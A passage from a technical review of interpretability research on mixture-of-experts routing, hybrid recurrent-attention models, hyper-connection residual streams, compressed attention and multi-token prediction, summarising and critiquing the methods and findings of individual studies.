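All of these networks ran 20% to 25% of their experts, so the comparison shows an effect of having more experts rather than of sparser routing. A separate experiment did make routing sparser, by increasing the total number of experts while the router always picked one. Superposition was lower there too, though those networks had only two or three features.

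Less superposition does not guarantee readable neurons. Chaudhari and colleagues call features "monosemantic" when they interfere little with each other, but two features can be at right angles, without interfering, while both use the same two neurons. The dense toy network also reconstructed its input more accurately than the MoE versions at every level of feature sparsity. Its loss was about 0.03 to 0.08 lower, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. So in this setting, the MoE versions were somewhat less accurate because they had less superposition.

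### Probing single neurons in released models

Herbst and colleagues looked for the effect in twelve released models, six dense and six MoE, with k-sparse probing. They chose 58 concepts: parts of speech, elements of LaTeX markup, elements of program code, and simple properties of text such as whether a token contains a digit. For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them positive examples. In every dense layer, and in every expert of every MoE layer, they then did the following:

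1. In the MoE models, they discarded the tokens that the router had not sent to the expert.
2. They picked the k neurons whose average activation differed most between positive and negative examples.
3. They trained a linear classifier on those k neurons with three quarters of the tokens and scored it on the rest.
4. They reported the score of the best layer, or of the best expert in any layer.

The score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) and recall (the share of positive examples that the classifier finds). In the MoE models, a single neuron often gave a nearly perfect F1. Single neurons in the dense models scored much lower, and the gap narrowed as k rose toward 64.

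Herbst and colleagues conclude that expert neurons are less polysemantic than neurons in dense models. They argue that total size does not explain the gap, because OLMoE-1B-7B scored higher than OLMo-7B, a dense model from the same family that uses seven times as many parameters per token. Scores also rose as routing became sparser. Mixtral-8x7B scored noticeably lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, but still higher than the dense models it was compared with.

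Part of this result may come from the design of the test. At k = 1, each dense layer puts forward one neuron for a concept, and so does each expert. OLMo-7B therefore has 32 candidates, and OLMoE has 16 × 64 = 1,024. The counts for all six MoE models follow from their numbers of layers and experts:

| Model | Share of experts active | Candidates per concept | Average tokens left per expert |
|---|---|---|---|
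| Mixtral-8x7B | 25% | 256 | 1,250 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 12.5% | 768 | 625 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 12.5% | 1,024 | 625 |
| ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B | 9% | about 1,800 | about 450 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 6% | about 3,000 | about 310 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6% | 6,144 | about 310 |

Suppose the candidates' scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.05, in both dense and MoE models. The best of 36 candidates, the number in the dense Qwen3-4B, would average about 0.81, and the best of 6,144 about 0.89. Models with sparser routing have more candidates, so choosing the best one could by itself make scores rise as routing gets sparser. Mixtral was also the only model the researchers loaded in 8-bit precision.

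Some of the advantage is real, because a model with more candidates is more likely to have a neuron that marks import statements, and anyone who needs such a neuron can use it. But the best of 6,144 candidates is weak evidence about a typical neuron. Its score may also be partly luck, because a test on a quarter of 310 tokens is noisy. If the same tokens are used both to pick the best expert and to score it, its score will be too high.

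The router's filtering also raises the scores. A neuron that responds to both digits and surnames would often give false positives for digits in a dense layer. In an expert that never receives surnames, its score for digits is perfect, even though its weights would still respond to surnames. Filtering can also unbalance the examples. If nine of every ten tokens that reach an expert are positive, a classifier that always predicts "positive" has an F1 of 0.95 without using any neuron. Herbst and colleagues filter deliberately, to measure the expert on the inputs it normally gets, so their scores reflect both the router and the neurons.

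A fairer comparison would divide each dense layer into as many random groups of neurons as there are experts, test both on the same kind of filtered tokens, and choose the best performers on separate data. Without it, the evidence supports the narrower claim that, for most of these concepts, an MoE model has at least one expert in which a single neuron marks the concept among the tokens that the expert receives. A text-matching rule can also find most of these concepts. The test does not cover concepts such as deception, which matter more in a safety audit.

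### Labels for whole experts

Herbst and colleagues then treated the whole expert as the unit of analysis. They measured an expert's activity at a token as the size of its output times its router weight. A language model wrote a one-sentence label for each expert from the 20 passages in which the expert was most active and the tokens that the logit lens associates with its output. To test the label, they asked a language model to use it to sort 20 other passages, ten from that expert and ten from others in the same layer. They did this for hundreds of experts in OLMoE, ERNIE and Qwen3, and most labels had an F1 above 0.8.

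The labels describe narrow tasks. One OLMoE expert continues chemical suffixes such as "-amine", another closes LaTeX brackets, and a Qwen3 expert handles the administrative geography of Iran. Herbst and colleagues call experts fine-grained task specialists. They consider earlier descriptions of experts, either as specialists in broad subjects or as detectors of particular tokens, incomplete.

Two further tests in support of this view are weaker than they look. In one, a language model wrote new sentences to match the labels of 30 OLMoE experts. For example, in "We need to address the elephant in the room", the matching expert should run at "the" and raise the logit of "room". The expert was usually among the top eight contributors in its layer, but OLMoE runs only eight of its 64 experts per token, so this mostly shows that the router selected the expert. That is still informative, because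 random selection would pick the expert only 12.5% of the time. The control, which used sentences written for other experts, is not informative, because the router left the expert out in 80% of cases and random selection would leave it out in 87.5%.

The other test divides the vocabulary into 10 to 5,000 clusters and measures how far the tokens that an expert promotes deviate from the layer's average. In late layers the deviation was largest with 5,000 clusters, which Herbst and colleagues take as evidence of fine-grained specialisation. But finer clusters nearly always give a larger deviation, because merging clusters can only reduce the measured deviation or leave it unchanged.

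### Several unrelated themes per expert

*RouterInterp* retests these labels on a harder test set. For each expert, it uses 15 passages in which the router selected the expert at least once and 85 in which it never did. Labels made with the method of Herbst and colleagues had an F1 of 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. These scores are not directly comparable with the earlier 0.8, because always predicting "active" gives an F1 of 0.67 when half the passages are positive and only 0.26 when 15% are. The positive passages also differ. Herbst and colleagues took theirs from the tokens where an expert's output was largest, while *RouterInterp* drew on all tokens that the router sent to the expert. A label can describe an expert's strongest outputs well and still not fit most of the tokens it processes. On OLMoE, 19% of the labels were so narrow that they scored zero.

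*RouterInterp* proposes "superposed specialisation" as the explanation, meaning that an expert handles a collection of unrelated narrow topics. For instance, one expert responds to C and C++ preprocessor directives and also to spices and herbs. This could be efficient because texts rarely involve both topics, so the expert can handle each with little interference. Load balancing may also contribute to this specialisation, because all the experts must be used even when one subject dominates a training batch.

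To test the idea, the researchers found the 20 SAE features that best predict when the router selects a given expert. They had a language model describe every feature, and sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. An expert with a single domain would have all 20 features in one cluster. If the features were scattered at random over 50 equal clusters, the expected number would be

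50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6

The averages measured in one late layer of each model were 11.3 for gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 for OLMoE. An expert's features are therefore more closely related than random ones, but the averages are only about a third of the way from the value expected by chance to the value expected if all the features came from a single domain.

Both ends of this scale are approximate. A domain such as mathematics could easily cover several of the 50 clusters, so a coherent expert might score above 1. The method also assigns each feature to at most one expert, which could split a theme that two experts share. Real clusters differ in size, which would bring the chance figure below 16.6 and closer to the measured values. The result is strong evidence against each expert covering one narrow topic, but weaker evidence against each covering one broad topic.

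*RouterInterp* also uses the features to write better explanations of the experts. For each expert, a language model reads passages grouped by 45 predictive features, including passages where the feature is active but the router did not select the expert. These explanations scored 0.49 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.60 on OLMoE, compared with 0.30 and 0.34 for a list of the tokens that most often go to the expert. Most of the improvement on gpt-oss-20b does not require SAE features, because explanations that a language model wrote from ordinary passages scored 0.42.

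A score of 0.49 still leaves much of the routing unexplained. In one version of the method with almost the same score, precision was 0.47, so more than half of the positive predictions were wrong. Linear classifiers that used the SAE features directly scored much higher, at 0.73 on one layer of gpt-oss-20b and 0.74 on one layer of OLMoE. Routing is therefore more predictable than the written explanations suggest, and much of the information is lost when it is put into prose.

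Other researchers have found experts that favour Spanish, programming or refusals. *RouterInterp* does not dispute these findings, but points out that an expert involved in refusals, for example, may also have other functions.

### Routing as geometry

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, start from the router's arithmetic. A router multiplies the vector h at a token by a matrix P to get one score per expert, so the scores of two tokens differ by

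P h₁ − P h₂ = P (h₁ − h₂)

Similar vectors must therefore get similar scores, but two very different vectors can also get the same scores, because P reduces thousands of dimensions to a few dozen or a few hundred scores. Measurements on five models showed this pattern. In this account, experts specialise because the model's internal vectors have structure, and explaining the experts is at least as hard as explaining those vectors.

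Wang and colleagues then give three reasons to doubt that routing follows human categories. For one, they took 60 language models' solutions to 30 competition mathematics problems and compared which experts the solutions activated in three MoE models. Solutions to the same problem by different language models shared about 60% of their most-used experts, no more than solutions to different problems by the same language model. Routing apparently depends as much on the writer's style as on the problem.

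Routing on a prompt also did not predict routing on the answer. One model used nearly identical experts to read both prompts in a related pair, but for some pairs it used very different experts to generate the two answers. An auditor who records routing only on prompts could miss this difference.

In the most extreme case, the late layers of gpt-oss-20b used the same experts while processing two unrelated prompts, a hard exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon. Keeping only 12 of the 32 experts in the last two layers raised the prediction loss on prompts by less than 10%, but raised it substantially when the text included an answer. Wang and colleagues suspect that the late layers were preparing the opening of the reply, which is nearly the same for every prompt. They saw nothing comparable in an ERNIE model without a reasoning stage.

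Most of these results compare whole texts by how often each one uses each expert. Two texts can use the same experts equally often but at different tokens, so the results don't rule out that an expert has a clear function at the level of single tokens.

### What an expert contributes

A study of the experts' outputs gives a tidier picture. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SAE Interprets MoE*, trained SAEs on the output of three layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The layer's output is a weighted sum of expert outputs, and the SAE computes each active feature by a linear map plus a constant. The strength of feature i therefore splits exactly into one term per expert:

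zᵢ = Σⱼ gⱼ (wᵢ · Eⱼ(x)) + bᵢ

Here wᵢ is the feature's direction in the encoder, and gⱼ and Eⱼ(x) are the router weight and output of expert j. Suppose two experts have router weights of 0.25 and 0.15, and the dot products of their outputs with wᵢ are 4 and 40. They contribute 1.0 and 6.0, so the expert with the lower router weight accounts for 86% of their combined contribution. Counting how often the router selects each expert would not measure this difference.

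Contributions were concentrated in a few experts. In layer 30, the top expert for a feature supplied 51% of the feature's activation on average, although the largest router weight averaged 23%. Zhuo and colleagues call an expert dominant for a feature if it supplies at least a fifth of the feature's activation, averaged over a large corpus. By this measure, 57% to 62% of the features in each layer had exactly one dominant expert, and 85% to 93% had one or two.

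The features that an expert dominates often share a theme. For one expert in layer 30, a language model judged that 86.7% of the sampled features concerned Java development, compared with 1.9% of features from other experts. The share was 78.6% for front-end web code in another expert and 78.1% for geometry in a third. These are among the clearest cases, and some experts mix themes. Expert 72, for example, combines algorithms and data structures with exercise and health, the kind of pairing that *RouterInterp* describes. The study covers one model, and SAE features are imperfect units because an SAE can split one concept across several features.

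The four studies of released models line up as follows:

| Unit | Study | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons inside an expert | Herbst and colleagues | One neuron in the best expert often marks a concept, among the tokens the expert receives |
| Inputs sent to an expert | *RouterInterp* | Several unrelated themes per expert |
| Frequency with which a text uses each expert | Wang and colleagues | Depends on the writer about as much as on the problem |
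| Features an expert drives | Zhuo and colleagues | One or two experts per feature, and a clear theme for some experts |

These results are compatible. A Qwen3 expert processes about 6% of all tokens on average, far more than Java's share of ordinary text. The Java expert must therefore handle a lot of other material, even though most of the features it dominates concern Java. Auditors can usually trace an active Java feature to one or two experts, but they can't infer that a text contains Java just because the Java expert ran.

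Some disagreement remains. Herbst and colleagues hold that one short label captures most experts, but their labelling method does poorly on a broader sample of routing from the same OLMoE model. The contrast between Java experts and eleven-cluster experts is harder to assess. Qwen3's experts may really be narrower, since it has 128 per layer, while OLMoE has 64 and gpt-oss-20b has 32. Neither SAE study examined both the inputs and the outputs of the same experts.

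### Methods and designs that exploit routing

Even if an expert has no simple theme, knowing which experts ran may help other tools. Bistras and Johnson (2026) tested this in *The Router Already Knows* with NR-SAE, which gives each expert its own small dictionary. They trained it on one layer of Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which runs eight of 128 experts per token. Each dictionary has 512 features, up to four of which are active when its expert runs. Each token therefore uses up to 32 of the 4,096 features belonging to its eight experts, and the other experts' 61,440 features are unavailable.

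Three control versions also use up to 32 features per token. Two choose the dictionary by router rank, the expert's position when experts are ordered by their scores for the token. The third has the same dictionaries as NR-SAE but randomly reassigns them to experts for every text. The table gives the share of variance in the experts' outputs that each version explained after ten million tokens of training, first as an SAE and then as a transcoder, which predicts the outputs from the layer's input.

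| How the dictionary is chosen | Features stored | Candidates per token | SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By expert (NR-SAE) | 65,536 | 4,096 | 0.518 | 0.432 |
| By rank, large dictionaries | 65,536 | 65,536 | 0.481 | 0.347 |
| By rank, small dictionaries | 4,096 | 4,096 | 0.458 | 0.371 |
| By expert, reassigned at random | 65,536 | 4,096 | 0.387 | 0.118 |

NR-SAE won every comparison, with all three random seeds. Some of this advantage may come from geometry. Each expert has 704 neurons and writes to a residual stream with 2,816 dimensions, so its outputs span at most a quarter of those dimensions. Knowing which expert produced an output therefore identifies the subspace it lies in before the dictionary is trained. Bistras and Johnson did not measure how much of the advantage this explains.

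The method did not save training time either. NR-SAE selects from a sixteenth as many candidates as the version with large dictionaries, yet its SAE took 1.10 to 1.12 times as long to train. The controls also don't include an ordinary SAE trained on the layer's combined output, which most researchers would otherwise use. Better reconstruction does not make features more meaningful to people, and the study did not test whether these features were.

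*Mixture of Wide Experts* (Mankash, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) changes the model instead of the tool. In a standard MoE layer, every selected expert can write to every coordinate of the residual stream, so the outputs of different experts overlap. In this design, each expert reads the whole vector but writes to only one coordinate. The layer has 768 experts, one for each coordinate, and 38 experts run for each token.

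They trained this design, a dense model and a standard MoE model on 10 billion tokens each. To measure readability, a language model described each coordinate from passages that activate it strongly, then rated how well the description fitted new passages, giving a score r between 0 and 1. Vague descriptions fit almost anything, so the researchers also measured the score q of descriptions borrowed from other coordinates, and reported

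(r − q) / (1 − q)

| Model | Readability of output coordinates | Prediction loss |
|---|---|---|
| Wide experts | 0.523 | 2.417 |
| Dense | 0.375 | 2.452 |
| Standard MoE | 0.268 | 2.22 |

The standard MoE model had the least readable outputs, although it ran 5% of its experts, the same share as the wide design. This is compatible with the findings about neurons inside experts, because adding several experts' outputs in shared coordinates can obscure what was clear inside each one. Sparse routing alone therefore does not make the whole layer easier to read.

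The wide design was more readable than the standard MoE model but predicted text much worse, though the standard model had a third more parameters and used 3.3% more computation. The wide design's loss was 0.2 higher, which means it gave the correct next token about 18% less probability, as a geometric average. It predicted only slightly better than the dense model, so it lost most of the benefit that leads developers to choose MoE. An SAE trained on the dense model's outputs reached a readability of 0.489, nearly as good as the wide design without an SAE. These are small models, and the readability figures come from one model of each type.

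*DeepSeek-V4* describes hash-routed layers that replace the dense feed-forward networks used in the first layers of DeepSeek-V3. Their routing is completely predictable because it depends only on the token's identity, so the whole rule fits in a lookup table. The token "apple" goes to the same experts in a recipe and in a bug report. Learned routers near the input may already behave similarly. In gpt-oss-20b, Wang and colleagues found that the experts for "apple" in everyday and programming contexts overlapped heavily in the first layer and less in later ones.

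Token statistics would perfectly explain routing in these layers, unlike in gpt-oss-20b, where they explained it poorly. But a hash function assigns tokens without regard to meaning, so the tokens that share an expert may have nothing in common. An auditor can predict every selection in these layers and still have to work out what each expert does with its tokens.

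## Measurements inside models with recurrent layers, compressed attention or several residual streams

Expert routing changes only the feed-forward networks, so researchers can still study an MoE model's attention with the usual tools. But a hybrid model replaces most of its attention layers with recurrent ones. In NVIDIA's Nemotron-H, only four of the 28 layers that move information between tokens use attention. To trace how such a model finds a fact in its prompt, researchers have to follow the information through both kinds of layer.

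Researchers first studied purely recurrent models. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, cite studies from 2024 and 2025 that located factual recall inside Mamba and found that several methods for studying transformers also work on recurrent models. Those studies could not show what recurrent and attention layers each do in a model that has both. Three papers from the autumn of 2026 address that question.

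### Recurrent layers prepare the lookup, attention performs it

Zeng and colleagues gave models a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key. An attention head can find the right entry by matching its query against the stored keys, but something has to put "mango" into the query first. To find out what does, they treated each run of consecutive recurrent layers as a block and intervened in two ways:

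- **Removal:** they set the output of a block's recurrent layers to zero at every token.
- **Transplant:** they took a block's output at the last token of a prompt that asks about one key, and copied it into a prompt with the same dictionary that asks about another.

In Qwen3.5-9B, transplanting the output of the recurrent block at layers 16 to 18 made the model answer the other prompt's question in 99 of 100 pairs. Transplanting the output of any other block had no effect. The transplant also shifted the attention of layer 19, the attention layer directly above, to the other prompt's entry. Zeng and colleagues then recomputed that layer's attention with either the query or the keys taken from a run without the block. The layer favoured the right entry on only about half of the prompts with the altered query, but on all of them with the altered keys. The recurrent block therefore builds the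 query that the attention layer uses to look up the entry.

Removing the same block left accuracy at 100%, because later attention layers recovered the answer. But the model's preference for the right answer halved, and layer 19's attention to the right entry fell from 83% to 6%. A researcher who measured only accuracy would have missed that the block determines what the model retrieves.

The mechanism may not depend on the type of recurrent layer. Zeng and colleagues removed the two corresponding blocks from Granite 4.0 7B, an IBM model with Mamba-2 layers, and inserted the single block from Qwen3.5-9B. They used linear maps to translate between the two models' vectors. Accuracy was 94%, compared with 18% when they disabled the recurrent part of the inserted block. The reverse replacement worked poorly, reaching 46%, compared with 35% without any block in that place.

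Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026), in *The Key Handoff*, studied questions that need two lookups, in twelve hybrid and dense models. A story says that the ball belongs to Alice and that Alice is in the office, and asks where the ball is. The model has to work out "Alice" before it can find her location. At each layer in turn, they copied the residual stream at the last token into a second story, in which Alice is in the garden and Bob is in the kitchen. Bob's fact stands in the same row as Alice's did in the first story. The result depends on what the copied vector contains:

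- a finished answer favours "office"
- the key "Alice" favours "garden"
- a pointer to the row favours "kitchen"

In every model, the effect of the key peaked just before a layer with attention and fell across that layer, while the effect of the finished answer rose. Attention layers accounted for 95% of that rise in Nemotron-H and at least seven eighths in every hybrid that alternates attention and recurrent layers. Eight attention heads in Nemotron-H's deciding layer reproduced almost the whole effect of the key. In Granite-H, eight heads reproduced 69% to 75% of it.

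Kale and colleagues also replaced the outputs of selected recurrent layers with outputs from a run in which the key was "Bob". This moved part of the lookup to Bob's location and weakened the lookup of Alice's. The recurrent layers therefore carry the key up to the attention heads that use it. The copied vector also contained some information about the row, though less than about the key.

A probe can find information that the model has already finished using. In all twelve models, a linear probe could still read the key from the residual stream after attention had converted it into an answer. In three of the hybrids, no attention layer came after this conversion, and the key no longer had any measurable effect of its own.

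### What the recurrent state holds

Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026) separated the two kinds of memory more directly in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*. They had each of nine hybrid models process a context, saved its KV cache and recurrent state, and then gave it a question with only one of the two in place. The table shows accuracy for two of the models on looking up a dictionary value, answering in a requested language, and adopting a persona such as a pirate.

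| Model | Task | Both memories | KV cache only | Recurrent state only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | Lookup | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.00 |
| | Language | 0.96 | 0.01 | 0.62 |
| | Persona | 0.74 | 0.08 | 0.63 |
| Falcon-H1-34B | Lookup | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| | Language | 0.96 | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| | Persona | 0.80 | 0.33 | 0.18 |

With the recurrent state alone, dictionary lookups failed completely in all nine models. The state did better than the KV cache at preserving the requested language in all nine, and at preserving the persona in all but two of the Falcon models. When Qwen3.5-9B had only the KV cache of a context with an instruction to answer in French, it could usually name the requested language but almost never answered in it.

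Deleting one memory puts a model in a condition it never reaches in normal use, which could cause some of these failures. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also combined the KV cache from one context with the recurrent state from another, so that both parts came from ordinary processing. In the 4- and 9-billion-parameter Qwen models, every answer gave the value from the context that supplied the KV cache, in the language requested in the context that supplied the recurrent state. In Falcon-H1-34B, 71% to 72% of answers did. The two memories therefore do play different roles, but the division is less consistent in some models.

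The recurrent state seems to keep the gist of a text. After a list with words such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream", Qwen3.5-9B with only its recurrent state classed "sleep" as a word from the list in 89% of cases, compared with 1% for unrelated words. Consistent with this, *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) found that disabling Qwen3.5's attention layers did more damage to question answering from a text, while disabling its recurrent layers did more damage to ordinary text prediction.

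None of these studies tested safety instructions. If safety instructions behave like language instructions, an auditor could find a rule intact in a hybrid model's KV cache and still not know whether the model will obey it.

Afendulev and colleagues discard only the state left over from the context, so their results are consistent with the finding that recurrent layers build the query. The recurrent layers still process the question, which supplies the key to look up.

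Researchers disagree about whether a recurrent state can serve as a memory for particular facts. Afendulev and colleagues conclude that it cannot. Kale and colleagues tested the recurrent layers after a model's last attention layer by replacing their state with one from a story in which Alice and Bob had swapped places. In four of seven hybrid models, this multiplied the odds of the newly stored location by 1.3 to 2.7. In normal operation the shift was too small to change the top answer, so a test that scores only exact answers would miss it.

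It is hard to predict from a model's design whether it does this kind of lookup. Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 does, but the 12-billion-parameter model from which NVIDIA pruned and distilled it does not. An auditor therefore has to test each hybrid model to rule out that it retrieves a fact through its recurrent layers.

### Which methods carried over

Several standard methods worked on hybrids without changes. Researchers trained linear probes on the residual stream, patched it at layer boundaries, patched single attention heads, and read the attention patterns of the remaining attention layers. The recurrent state needed new interventions because it has no separate entry for each token that a researcher could replace. All three teams replaced or deleted the whole state in one or more layers.

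Patching one layer at a time, which is common practice in transformers, could give misleading results. In Qwen3.5-0.8B and Qwen3.5-9B, transplanting a single recurrent layer never changed an answer, but transplanting the whole block of three redirected 99% of answers. In the smallest Granite model, transplanting one layer was enough to redirect 93%.

Software is another source of error. Afendulev and colleagues found that much public code for hybrid models uses a saved recurrent state only if the next tokens arrive one at a time. If the question arrives as a single chunk, the code starts from an empty state without warning, and the saved state appears to carry no information. They recommend checking that the saved state changes the logits. In one model, the largest logit change was exactly zero before they fixed the problem and 12.1 afterwards.

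Zeng and colleagues also compared six Qwen3.5 models of different sizes. The figures are apparently averages over three prompt formats, which would explain why some differ slightly from those above.

| Model | Blocks that set the query | Accuracy after removing them | Answers redirected by transplanting them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 1 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| 2B | 1 | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| 4B | 1 | 0.94 | 0.70 |
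| 9B | 1 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 27B | 5 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 35B-A3B (MoE) | 3 | 0.34 | 0.75 |

The circuit was more spread out in the two largest models, where no single block could redirect the answer. In the smaller models, the first attention layer to find the entry passes information on to the later ones, so changing one query changes them all. In the larger models, different blocks guide different attention layers, so a search that patches one place at a time would find little. The evidence comes from one model family and one artificial task, and removal affected the two large models very differently, so it is too early to extrapolate to models ten times their size.

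Circuit methods have also begun to influence efficient designs. *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen et al., 2026) used activation patching to find the attention heads in Qwen3-1.7B that matter most for retrieval. It kept full attention for those heads and gave the others linear attention. With a 7:1 ratio of linear to full-attention heads, the model matched the long-context performance of a conventional hybrid with a 3:1 ratio. Developers of such a model know which heads mattered most for retrieval before the conversion, although later training could move some of the retrieval to other parts of the model.

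### Several residual streams

The parallel residual streams in DeepSeek's V4 models complicate most of these methods too. The design behind them is called hyper-connections, and DeepSeek adopted it to improve the models' performance. In the notation of *DeepSeek-V4*, the streams at a token form the rows of a matrix X, and each layer updates them as follows:

X_(l+1) = B X_l + C F(A X_l)

The row of weights A combines the streams into one ordinary vector, which the layer F processes. The column C distributes the result over the streams, and B mixes the old streams with each other. The model computes part of A, B and C from each token's streams, so they vary from token to token.

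Take two streams that hold just one number each, 4 and 2. With A = (0.5, 0.5), the layer receives 3. Suppose it outputs 1, C sends 1.0 of that to the first stream and 0.2 to the second, and B keeps 90% of each stream in place and moves 10% to the other. The new streams are

0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 2 + 1.0 = 4.8

0.1 × 4 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.2 = 2.4

If B is unrestricted, signals can grow out of control over many layers, and DeepSeek found that training often became unstable. DeepSeek therefore requires B to have no negative entries and each of its rows and columns to sum to one. This version is called a manifold-constrained hyper-connection.

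The constraint also helps with interpretation. Because the columns add up to one, mixing moves content between streams without changing their total. In the example, the total rises from 6 to 7.2, and all of the increase comes from the layer's output. If a model's output stage uses the plain sum of the streams, direct logit attribution still works on that sum. But a middle layer receives its own weighted combination of the streams, A X, so a probe on the sum may miss what that layer receives.

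Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026), in *Ablate and Rescue*, point out that most interpretability methods assume a single residual stream. They trained and released a 781-million-parameter model with four streams. To compare the streams, they set two to zero at a given layer, restored one, and measured how much of the damage to the model's predictions this repaired. Streams 1 and 3 had fairly similar representations but were not interchangeable. After both were removed, restoring stream 3 repaired 82% of the damage on average, while restoring stream 1 repaired 67%.

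They also call streams 0 and 2 redundant, because restoring either one repaired 75% to 81% of the damage. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because they measured damage by KL divergence, which for small disturbances grows with the square of the disturbance. If two streams push the prediction in the same direction by equal amounts, restoring one halves the disturbance and removes three quarters of the divergence, even though the model was using both.

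In *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections*, Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) studied small four-stream models in which a single stream supplied most of each layer's input and received most of its output. They trained crosscoders, a variant of SAEs that describes all four streams with one shared set of features, and found that most features from layer 4 onward belonged mainly to this dominant stream. However, they assigned each feature to the stream where its direction had the largest norm, and the dominant stream also had the largest activations. Unless they first put the streams on a common scale, the feature count may partly reflect the size of its activations.

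A researcher who studied only the dominant stream would be on the wrong track in DeepSeek's released model. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, examined all 43 layers of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. They measured how widely each layer spreads its reading and writing with

n = 1 / Σ pⱼ²

where pⱼ is the share of stream j. Equal shares give 4, and shares of 70%, 20%, 10% and 0% give about 1.9. The average was 2.0 for reading and 1.8 for writing. But the favoured streams changed with depth. Streams 0 and 1 dominated most of the reading in the lower half of the model, and streams 2 and 3 most of it in the upper half. In 38% of cases, an attention or feed-forward block wrote mainly to a different stream from the one it mainly read. The contents of the streams also remained clearly different.

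Zhao and colleagues then simplified parts of the model and measured its perplexity, which rises as predictions get worse:

| Change to DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Increase in perplexity |
|---|---|
| No mixing between streams in layers 22–42 | 1.9% |
| No mixing between streams in layers 0–21 | 41% |
| Fixed average mixing in layers 0–21 | 0.2% |
| Each layer reads or writes only its top three streams | at most 2.7% |
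| Each layer reads or writes only its top two streams | 12–14% |

Given these results, auditors can treat the streams in the upper half as nearly separate residual streams. In the lower half, they can replace the token-dependent mixing with constant matrices, which has little effect on perplexity and makes it much easier to follow one layer's output upward. But perplexity is an average over ordinary text, and rare behaviours could depend on the parts that these changes remove.

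Some developers have dropped the mixing. *GHC* (2026) describes a simplified version in which B leaves every stream in place, and reports that several recent models use it, including one from Tencent. Each stream is then once more the sum of its starting vector and weighted layer outputs. *Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections for Parameter-Efficient Finetuning* (2026) applies the logit lens to a model with several streams and also ablates streams, because similarity between streams is a poor guide to their function. *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026) explores giving streams distinct roles from the start of training by assigning them different objectives.

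### Latent and sparse attention

Researchers have published far less about compressed attention. *Through the Bottleneck* examines latent attention in a 114-million-parameter model that stores 128 numbers per token in each layer, plus the positional key. In layer 12, a probe had 95.5% accuracy in detecting whether a token referred to a character in a story, whether it used the stored vector or the residual stream. But it identified the exact token with only 73% accuracy from the stored vector, compared with 97% from the residual stream. A probe of the cache alone can therefore miss information available elsewhere in the model.

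The stored vector keeps some positional information, although the paper concludes that it discards position. A probe assigned tokens to the right one of sixteen positions 22% of the time, compared with the 6% expected by chance. All five induction heads were in layer 12, which the paper tentatively attributes to the shared vector, but this can't be confirmed without an ordinary model trained on the same data, which the study lacks. The study added noise to early tokens and measured how much the stored vectors changed, but it didn't patch any activations, so it doesn't show whether the model uses those vectors. It also tested only one model, which is over 5,800 times smaller than DeepSeek-V3.

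There appears to be no published circuit or SAE study of DeepSeek's sparse attention or of the merged entries of CSA and HCA. The nearest work, *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025), describes how further training made GPT-2's attention much sparser, after which far fewer connections between heads accounted for the model's behaviour on a standard grammatical task. That training made the attention weights themselves sparse, whereas DeepSeek's indexer limits which entries the heads can use and can still leave them thousands of tokens to attend to, so the result doesn't apply to DeepSeek's design.

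The most heavily compressed designs in use are therefore the least examined. At a million tokens, the V4 models need about 2% of the KV cache that a common attention design needs. No one has published a measurement of whether a trained CSA layer blends its tokens evenly or mostly keeps one of them. Model size alone does not explain this gap, because Zhao and colleagues intervened throughout DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which contains both CSA and HCA, but studied its residual streams rather than its attention.

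## Controlled training comparisons: predicting one token or several

Comparisons between released models rarely isolate one design choice, because the models also differ in size, data and training recipe. Multi-token prediction (MTP) is easier to isolate. A researcher can train the same network twice on the same data, once with the ordinary next-token loss and once with extra losses for predicting later tokens, and then discard the parts that made those extra predictions. The two networks then have the same architecture, so any difference between them comes from the training objective, apart from random variation between runs.

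The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* compares two pairs of MoE models, one pair with 15.7 billion parameters per model and the other with 228.7 billion. One model in each pair also learned to predict one extra token. In the larger pair, the extra objective raised the score on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, from 44.5% to 53.7%, but lowered the score on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, from 67.5% to 66.6%. The loss on ordinary text barely changed, from 0.658 to 0.657 bits per byte, so two models can predict the next token about equally well and still differ in what they can do.

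HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the gain amounts to about 15 of them. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) adds that the comparison ignores the MTP module's extra training time. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), on models from the Chinese developer MiniMax, also reports better scores with MTP, with the largest gains on tasks that need reasoning. Benchmark scores don't show what changed inside the models, so researchers have studied that in much smaller ones.

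### Parallel heads and sequential modules

Gloeckle and colleagues at Meta introduced the parallel form of multi-token prediction in 2024. Its output heads all take the same final vector as input, and none receives the others' predictions, so the vector has to carry information about every predicted token.

To predict the token after next, DeepSeek-V3's sequential module first computes

h′ = M [norm(h) ; norm(e)]

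where h is the main model's final vector, e is the embedding of the true next token, M is a learned matrix, and the semicolon means that the two vectors are joined end to end. The module passes h′ through a transformer block of its own and then through the main model's unembedding matrix.

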